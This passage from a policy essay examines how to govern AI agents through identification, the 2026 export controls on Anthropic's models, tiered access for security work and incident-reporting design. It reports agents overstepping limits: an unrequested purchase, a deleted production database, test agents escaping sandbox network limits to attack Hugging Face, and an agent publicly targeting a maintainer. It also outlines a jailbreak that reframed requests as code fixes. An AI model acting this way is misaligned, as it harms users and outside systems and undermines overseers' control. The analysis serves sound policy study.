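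An identifier's effect on privacy depends on whom or what it identifies. A Web Bot Auth signature can be the same for all of a company's users, so it reveals little about any one of them. A credential that names the user, or a key unique to one person's agent, would let sites recognise that person wherever the agent went. Remote ID offers a reasonable compromise, since only the regulator can match a drone's serial number to a name. An agent could similarly give each site a different reference number, which its operator could connect to the user if a court required it.

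### The harms of 2025 and 2026

| Harm | Probable effect of identification |
|---|---|
| Operator's egg purchase | Prevented only if Fowler's permission had excluded purchases and the shop had checked it |
| Replit's deleted database | Unchanged, because the agent already had access to the database |
| Comet's undisclosed shopping | Amazon would have known about the agent and probably blocked it |
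| Hugging Face breach | Not prevented; possibly traced a few days sooner |
| Intrusions by Anthropic's models | Possibly traced much sooner, but only if the test systems signed every request automatically |

A record of Fowler's permission, or a shop that asked him to approve an agent's order, might have saved him money, but knowing which company ran Operator would not have.

Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI came forward. Agents breaking out of a test were unlikely to sign their requests, so OpenAI's network would have had to add the signatures. Even that might have failed, because the agents had bypassed the network limits and used other people's accounts on outside services. Hugging Face might have been able to trace the traffic only to those services.

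Automatic signing fits the Anthropic cases better, because the models there had an ordinary internet connection and did not need to break a barrier to use it. If Anthropic's network had signed all outgoing traffic, the organisations whose systems its models entered could have found the company's address in their own records and contacted it, without waiting for Anthropic to search its old logs. However, Web Bot Auth would have covered only the web traffic, and an intruder can also reach a server in other ways, such as a direct remote login.

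## Restrictions on particular capabilities, users and workplaces

A capability-specific restriction blocks some of an agent's uses, whereas identification leaves its capabilities unchanged. Keeping Waymo off freeways was fairly easy because freeways have clear boundaries. But when the US government tried in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, the company had to switch them off for everyone.

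### The June 2026 export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

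Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the researchers' paper, said they asked Fable to review code with known or deliberately planted flaws for security issues. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that test the repairs.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at about 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including those the requirement did not cover.

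Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He apparently gave no evidence for this risk. Anthropic learned of the suspected bypass from officials, who described it verbally. The government had helped test Fable before its release and, according to a person close to the company, had approved it.

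The government imposed the restrictions after researchers demonstrated a capability in a product already on sale. Nobody had reported any harm, and the capability was probably not new. Anthropic found that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

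The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* cites a report that White House officials were also concerned about Chinese access to Mythos. Comparisons with weaker models don't address that concern, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. But Anthropic was already giving Mythos only to selected partners, so the concern doesn't explain why the government restricted Fable too, unless officials thought the bypass could expose Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic says the bypass did not expose them.

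### A novel use of export law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The bureau has often done this in private letters to companies that export chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such letters usually concern particular buyers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreign national.

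The order's legal basis was doubtful. Customers use Fable over the internet and never receive a copy of it. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote access to software, without a transfer of the technology or source code, is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau had none. The military-intelligence rule also applies to specific countries, but the order covered Canadians as well. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

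A letter can be issued quickly. Commerce acted three days after the release, without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application involves. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). Without that review, no other department had to consider whether a Chinese model could already do the same thing.

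David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a different account of the days before the letter. He said the administration had offered Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a choice between fixing the bypass and withdrawing Fable, and that Amodei refused. If so, the order came after an attempt at persuasion, as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend. But Commerce still skipped the intermediate steps in their pyramid, such as setting a deadline for a repair while leaving the model on sale.

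### How the controls ended

The controls applied "until further notice", with no stated condition for lifting them. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable stayed offline. Mythos had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who its users were, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had promised to actively look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

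Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have to expire and state what would end them.

The final repair was far narrower than the order. Anthropic might have built it just as quickly with Fable still running, though losing all sales was a strong incentive. The order probably had more effect on other developers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process for sharing models before release and ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler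 told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that process, which makes it less voluntary.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos in later versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable's safeguards cover biology as well as cybersecurity, and organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos.

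Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as well as dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin. A user who tricks a classifier may then get only slightly past the boundary, to an answer that could do little damage. The margin also means that the classifiers refuse some requests from honest users.

Outside the restricted fields, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic lists only the Mythos score for its main cybersecurity tests because Fable's safeguards intervene, so it is hard to say how much capability an ordinary user loses in that field.

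Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
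| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An independent researcher can get Defense Access with a government identity document, a description of the work and, in some cases, a live photograph. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs an industry credential, such as a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and provide a recent test report, contract or client reference. All applicants for this level must also confirm that they have background checks and several technical controls in place.

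A refused applicant keeps access to Anthropic's general models and any lower level it qualifies for, and can apply again after seven days. Refusal matters little to a bank whose staff mostly patch known flaws, but it is serious for a new testing firm with skilled staff and no track record, because Defense Access does not cover the penetration tests it sells. Approval for internal work doesn't extend to work for clients, so the firm needs separate permission for each service. Anthropic does not yet approve security products that let customers prompt the model directly.

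Delay also affects defenders more than attackers, because a defender who follows the rules waits for a decision, while an attacker with another model does not. Even approved users find some permitted work blocked.

Like the export controls, this division was a response to a demonstrated capability, which Anthropic found in its own model. The division has no end date, and Anthropic has not published a condition for releasing Mythos to everyone. The conditions apply to each applicant, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A defender who is refused access cannot appeal to an outside body.

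Access has nonetheless widened. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* acknowledged that in August biologists and chemists still had to use the company's less capable Opus models, because Fable blocked professional biology questions. By November they could apply for access to Mythos through a dedicated programme. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, described in *Trusted access for biology research*, which asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation. This resembles the FAA's gradual loosening of its rules for commercial drones, except that the AI companies themselves decide how fast to widen access.

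### Limits by workplace

A workplace limit depends mainly on the employer. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, so no single company can switch it off for everyone. In 2026 Chinese authorities warned about its security risks, and news reports described limits on its use in state bodies and banks. The public warnings were advice, but it is less clear whether the reported limits were binding orders or strong recommendations, or whether they had an end date. The trigger seems to have been the risk of giving an agent broad access to an office computer, rather than a known loss at a particular bank.

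A bank can easily enforce such a limit on its own machines, because it controls them and can block unapproved software. It has much less control over an employee's laptop at home. The limit need not cover the whole office. A rule that kept agents off machines with access to live customer records would prevent a loss like the Replit deletion, and staff could still use agents to draft documents or write test code.

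American restrictions on workplaces have had other motives. In February 2026 the US defence department, now called the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The designation arose from a dispute over terms of use rather than from the usual triggers of harm, near miss or capability. The dispute also led some observers to suspect that the June export controls were aimed at the company more than at the risk.

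By the end of November, verified U.S. public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud service, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Government staff were among the users with privileged access five months after one department had taken the model away.

### Skills with two uses

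Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Moussouris argues that the Amazon researchers' prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders need a model to fix a bug, explain the repair and write a test that confirms it. A developer cannot remove that ability without making the model worse at repairs. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), experts warn that companies afraid of punishment may remove it anyway.

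Anthropic's new classifier partly supports her view. It stopped the technique, but it also refused more requests from programmers with ordinary bugs. But she overstates the case if she means that no useful line exists. Writing a test for a patch is quite different from planning a chain of exploits against a power company, and a classifier can separate those two even if it makes mistakes on cases in between.

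Restricting users works better than restricting functions when the same request can be harmless from the person who maintains a program and dangerous from someone trying to break into it. However, it requires checking users' identity and conduct, which is also difficult. Anthropic verifies applicants' identities but relies on them to attest to many of their security controls. Attackers could also steal an approved account. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived access keys.

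A common measure of severity would make the trigger less arbitrary. In June, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The measure would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique would probably score low on at least the first three, since weaker models could match its results, it unlocked a narrow behaviour and it took several manual steps. A regulator using this scale would have had little reason to remove Fable from sale. But regulators should not leave the scoring to developers, who will usually want a low score.

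### Other suppliers and downloaded models

When several suppliers offer the same capability, restricting one of them mostly moves its customers to the others. The June order left GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 available, although all three could find the same flaws. The order therefore kept little of what the Amazon report had shown to be dangerous from foreign intelligence services, and it cut Anthropic's customers off from everything else the two restricted models could do.

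Downloadable models are harder still to restrict. Fable's classifiers run on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can tighten them for everyone in a day. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine can leave the classifiers out. An export order might stop a developer from publishing the next version, but it cannot bring back copies that people already have. Open-source agents make restriction harder too, because their users can often switch to another supplier's model and keep the same software.

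The best reason to restrict a model like Mythos is that attackers have no immediate replacement if it can do something no other model can. But that advantage may be short-lived. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%, while the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 also did better on the other cybersecurity test that Anthropic reports. A restriction on Mythos 5.1 alone would soon have missed an equally capable model from the same company.

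Anthropic's verification programme avoids this by also covering its Opus and Sonnet models. A government could likewise define the restricted ability rather than list model names, as Lutnick did. The restriction would last longer, but it would cover more products each year as ordinary models improved, and more defenders would have to apply for permission to do routine work.

### Preserved benefits and false assurance

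The main argument for narrow limits is that agents' most dangerous abilities are a small part of what people use them for. Fable's users can still write software, analyse data and do most scientific work. The broader June order also took Mythos from the people who were using it for defence, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered.

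Critics can answer that a narrow limit makes a system look safer than it is. Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made immune to bypasses. A company that reads about Fable's safeguards might relax its own defences, even though attackers could find a new technique or use a different model. Broad limits are open to the same objection, since June's foreign ban on two models could have reassured people even though the same abilities were on sale elsewhere.

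The objection is stronger for incidents in which nobody intended misuse. Vetting customers reduces the chance that a criminal will direct an agent at a hospital, but it does not stop an agent from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents when those agents broke into outside systems, so vetting users would not have prevented those intrusions, nor would it have prevented Operator's egg purchase. For such harms, limits on what an agent can access or spend matter more than limits on who may use it.

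## What small incidents can show, and when they justify a rule

Most of the agent incidents that might justify new limits have done little damage. Whether they justify a rule depends partly on how much we can learn from them about worse events. The best-known argument that small accidents predict large ones comes from workplace safety, and its original version is weak.

### Heinrich's triangle

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich used insurance industry data to study about 50,000 workplace incidents. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. As Bracco and Ivaldi (2023) explain in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, managers still use his triangle showing these ratios, and companies still teach it to workers. Many have taken it to mean that the proportions are roughly constant,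 and that preventing small accidents also prevents large ones because they have the same causes.

The evidence for a fixed ratio is poor. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original data are not available. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Heinrich's ratio would give 91%, 9% and 0.3%.

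The evidence on shared causes is mixed. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) cites studies on both sides, along with Fred Manuele's argument that deaths often occur without any warning from lesser incidents. Yorio and Moore examined records from more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines with more low-severity incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next, but whether the results formed a triangle depended on how Yorio and Moore sorted injuries by severity.

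A follow-up, *Lagging or leading?* by Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), covered 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. After adjusting for hours worked, each extra near miss was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal accident the following year. Ten extra near misses would therefore mean odds about a third higher, which is a useful warning but far from a reliable prediction. Permanently disabling injuries, though more serious than near misses, had no significant association with the odds of a fatal accident.

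Mines also reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal accident, perhaps partly because people report more carefully once a colleague has died. Similarly, in 2026, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own logs. A rise in disclosed incidents can simply mean that companies have started looking for them.

### Incidents that share a cause with a disaster

In the mining records, near misses are specific events such as unplanned roof falls, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes and failures of hoisting equipment. All of these can kill miners, so it makes sense that they give some warning. They suggest a narrower claim than Heinrich's, that a small incident is informative if its cause could also produce a disaster. A roof fall in an empty tunnel meets this test, but cut fingers don't, even if a mine has many of them.

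The apparently harmless escape that OpenAI noticed in May 2026 easily meets the test, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face six weeks later escaped and shared information in much the same way. The Replit deletion also meets it, because an agent with unrestricted access to a live database could delete a hospital's records as easily as a list of executives.

Operator's egg purchase is less informative. A confirmation step that fails for groceries might also fail for a large bank transfer, so the incident is relevant to rules on payments. It is almost no evidence of whether agents will attack computer networks, and a hundred more unwanted grocery orders would not change that.

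This test is hard to apply because somebody has to know the cause. Companies often have the evidence but no reason to share it, particularly when nobody was hurt.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA had NASA run the system because NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details from each report, and the FAA generally cannot use a report to take enforcement action. According to Wei and Heim, NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975, some with information not available elsewhere.

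The model has not worked well outside aviation. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers may behave more like railroads than airlines, because they compete intensely, guard technical details and have almost no unions. Unions helped to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

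A reporting channel for individual employees might get around some of this reluctance. The staff who noticed the agent in May could have described it to a neutral body without waiting for OpenAI to decide whether the law required a report. Anonymity would be hard to guarantee, though, because only a few people may know about a particular test.

A reporting system can make some reports mandatory and still protect the people who file them. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, by Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), cites an EU aviation regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and takes a non-punitive approach to those who report.

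Wei and Heim examined nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, dams and healthcare, and identified seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make.

| Choice | Options | Aviation's confidential system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies accountable | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others; a regulator or another body | Aviation staff, to NASA |
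| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the risk developed | A flaw, exposure to the flaw, a near miss or actual harm | Mainly flaws and near misses |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Identifying details removed |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Feedback on hazards |

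The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices about its design. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer its near misses, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and for accountability. They cite evidence that compulsory reports can reduce harm. In states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, which suggests that lawmakers should carefully draft the exemptions for tests in AI reporting laws.

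### What a report needs to reveal a cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from accident investigation to AI agents. They look for causes in the system's design, the context in which the agent worked, and how it processed its task. They use the term "cognitive errors" for cases where an agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a sound plan incorrectly, but they do not assume that agents think like people.

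Applied to Operator's purchase, the framework gives several possible explanations, each of which requires different evidence.

| Where the cause might lie | Possible explanation | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding did not recognise Instacart's order button as a purchase | System documentation and a log of recent changes |
| Context | Instacart had a saved card, so nothing prompted the agent to stop for payment details | Tool information, including account permissions and the contents of the cart at each step |
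| Processing | The agent treated a request to find cheap eggs as a request to buy them | Activity logs with the user's request, the pages the agent saw, its written reasoning and its actions |

Each explanation needs a different fix. Even with the logs, investigators might not be able to tell which one is right, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. They may therefore need to rerun the incident with the same model version and settings, which requires the developer's help.

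They also need the developer to have kept the records. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days. They recommend longer periods where mistakes could be serious, such as when an agent can spend from a user's account.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to determine what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. They would add every change to the agent's memory, the messages it exchanged with other agents, and a record of who delegated the task and with what permissions. An attacker might plant a false instruction in an agent's memory long before it has any effect. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for a slow attack.

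More detailed records also create risks. A compromised agent might alter its own logs, so the proposal calls for developers to store them where an agent cannot change them. A competitor might provoke a reportable incident to force a company to disclose secrets. To limit leaks, the proposal favors standard categories over written accounts. Categories are enough for public statistics, but an investigator looking for a cause will usually need the full sequence of events. The proposal rests on expert judgment and includes no tests on actual incidents.

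### What the public record shows now

*The Agent Incident Registry*, by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), is the most systematic attempt so far to collect publicly reported agent incidents. Its search of 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records, running from 2022 to early September 2026, each with a supporting quotation. One person assigned the labels and another checked every record.

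| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly, usually by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81, or 24%, involved actual harm. Nobody knows how many agents worked without incident, so this share is not a failure rate. It also depends heavily on which websites supplied the records, and would be 40% without the ten that supplied the most. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to compare companies or estimate risk, much as NASA says its aviation reports cannot show how often incidents happen.

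Only five of the 92 failures without an attacker were harmless. If agents are at all like mines or hospitals, harmless failures should far outnumber harmful ones, so public records must be missing nearly all the near misses that would give early warning. A company that catches its agent in time has little reason to announce it.

The incident records also lack most of the evidence about causes. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources gave no information on how the safeguards performed. The agent's level of access to its tools could not be established for any of them. This gap is serious because excessive access was central to the Replit deletion.

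The registry is already useful for designing tests. The researchers compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, and found that every case involves an attacker who plants instructions for the agent to read. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database without being attacked. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents and so has an interest in such findings, but anyone can verify this gap by reading the test cases.

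### When small incidents should count together

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. They cover:

- whether AI was a cause
- whether the law excludes the field, such as military use
- whether the event calls for an immediate response, such as a loss of control or the theft of a model
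- whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
- how severe the harm is
- whether it is spreading across borders
- whether it has irreversible effects in other countries
- whether a near miss revealed a fault that other systems may have.

The paper applies the criteria to ten cases. Five warranted an international response, two warranted an alert and three warranted neither. One of the alerts concerned a coding agent that researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Ten hand-picked cases are a small test, and the paper acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some differently.

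The root-cause criterion turns the narrower version of Heinrich's idea into a rule. EU financial regulations set a precedent by requiring firms to combine computer incidents with the same cause when assessing how serious they are. Under the criterion, a thousand unwanted purchases caused by one broken confirmation step would count as a single large incident. California's law and the AI Act mostly assess each event separately, so each purchase could fall below their thresholds.

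Gomez and colleagues also borrow from the way banks monitor fraud. A bank expects some losses and acts when they exceed a set level. A developer could report a sudden rise in unapproved purchases after a software update without having to report each purchase. This would avoid overwhelming the regulator with reports, but it requires a reliable baseline, and only the developer has the data to calculate one.

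### How companies and governments have responded

An incident report is only useful if it leads to action. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article per entry. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and classified 6,893 entries. Investigation was the most common response, reported in about a third of the classified entries. Depending on the database, courts, police or regulators took action in 34–45% of classified entries. Companies or authorities restricted the system or its use in 20–25%, and the responsible party denied the problem or avoided responding in 3–4%.

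The figures cover AI in general and do not show whether any response worked. The share for legal action is probably too high, because journalists report lawsuits more readily than companies' internal fixes. Outright denial seems uncommon, though a company that stays silent rarely makes the news.

Italy's 2023 action against ChatGPT is a good example of a quick, reversible restriction. After a data breach exposed users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, fixed several of the problems and resumed service that spring while the investigation continued.

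### The case for acting early

In 2024 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that governments should set up incident reporting while the stakes were still relatively low. It warned that the opportunity was closing as AI spread. The same reasoning applies to agents, although the intrusions of 2026 have already raised the stakes.

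Early rules are also easier to follow. Building good logs into a new agent takes less work than adding them after thousands of businesses depend on it. Drone owners had a similar problem when they had to fit identification modules to older aircraft. A common reporting format is easier to agree on before each company has its own. According to CSET, voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

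The strongest argument for a rule is that, without a duty to report, governments cannot find out how common harmless failures are. This justifies reporting duties much better than restrictions. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, which is less harmful than depriving people of a useful product through an unnecessary restriction.

### The case against

Critics of early rules can point out that the incidents people hear about are not typical. The registry's count and the FAA's count of drone sightings both depend heavily on who reports and why.

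Public alarm can make this worse. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what they called an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example, so discussion of a vivid event makes the danger seem more plausible, which leads to more discussion. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming indifferent to the victims. Politicians then face pressure to act, whatever the actual risk. One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples was the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal, New York, in the late 1970s.

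Rogue agents could easily set off a cascade, but there is little sign so far that a cascade has produced bad law. Congress was drafting its reporting bills before OpenAI's announcement. A small group can also overreact to a vivid example. The hastiest measure of 2026, the export controls on Anthropic's models, came from officials who had heard about one demonstration, not from a public outcry.

Early rules may also fit the last incident too closely. After the Hugging Face breach, a law might have required developers to keep tests off the internet. That would have been sensible, but it would not have helped with the slow shutdown in September or with an agent that misuses access it legitimately has. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by basing rules on the causes of incidents. For example, limiting an agent's permissions to what its task requires would have helped with several of them.

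The burden on small companies is harder to avoid, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a company needs one more employee, at $200,000 a year, to maintain logs and handle reports, that is 0.04% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 10% for one earning $2 million. Exempting small companies removes the burden but also hides their incidents, and their agents can delete a customer's database just as a large company's can. A better compromise would be to ask small companies only for a short notice and basic logs, and leave full investigations to larger developers or a public body.

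### Expiry dates, reviews and adjustable thresholds

A common reply to these objections is that rules can expire, so a mistaken one need not last. Expiry dates are most useful for restrictions, because the regulator must show that the danger still exists before renewing them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a new finding every 90 days.

However, expiry dates do not guarantee that lawmakers will reconsider a rule. Congress attached them to 16 sections of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 2001, and made 14 of those sections permanent in 2006. Expiry dates also suit reporting duties less well, because a reporting system becomes more valuable as it accumulates comparable records, and a company that expects the duty to lapse in two years has less reason to build good logs.

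A review clause, which requires officials to re-examine a rule by a certain date, avoids a sudden lapse. But the rule may determine what evidence the reviewers see. If companies must report only deaths and enormous losses, the reviewers may receive no reports and conclude that nothing is wrong. They should also look at events below the reporting threshold, drawing on registries, independent researchers and confidential reports from staff.

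Thresholds that a regulator can change without new legislation are probably the best way to handle uncertainty. But NHTSA's two revisions of its crash-reporting order mostly relaxed it, often at industry's request. Such thresholds can steadily weaken if the companies that bear the cost of reporting are the only ones following the issue.

Each change also makes it harder to compare reports from before and after. To limit both problems, a regulator could publish the reasons and evidence for each revision and, for a few months, collect a sample of reports under the old threshold as well as the new one. It could then tell whether reports fell because agents had become safer or only because companies were required to report less.
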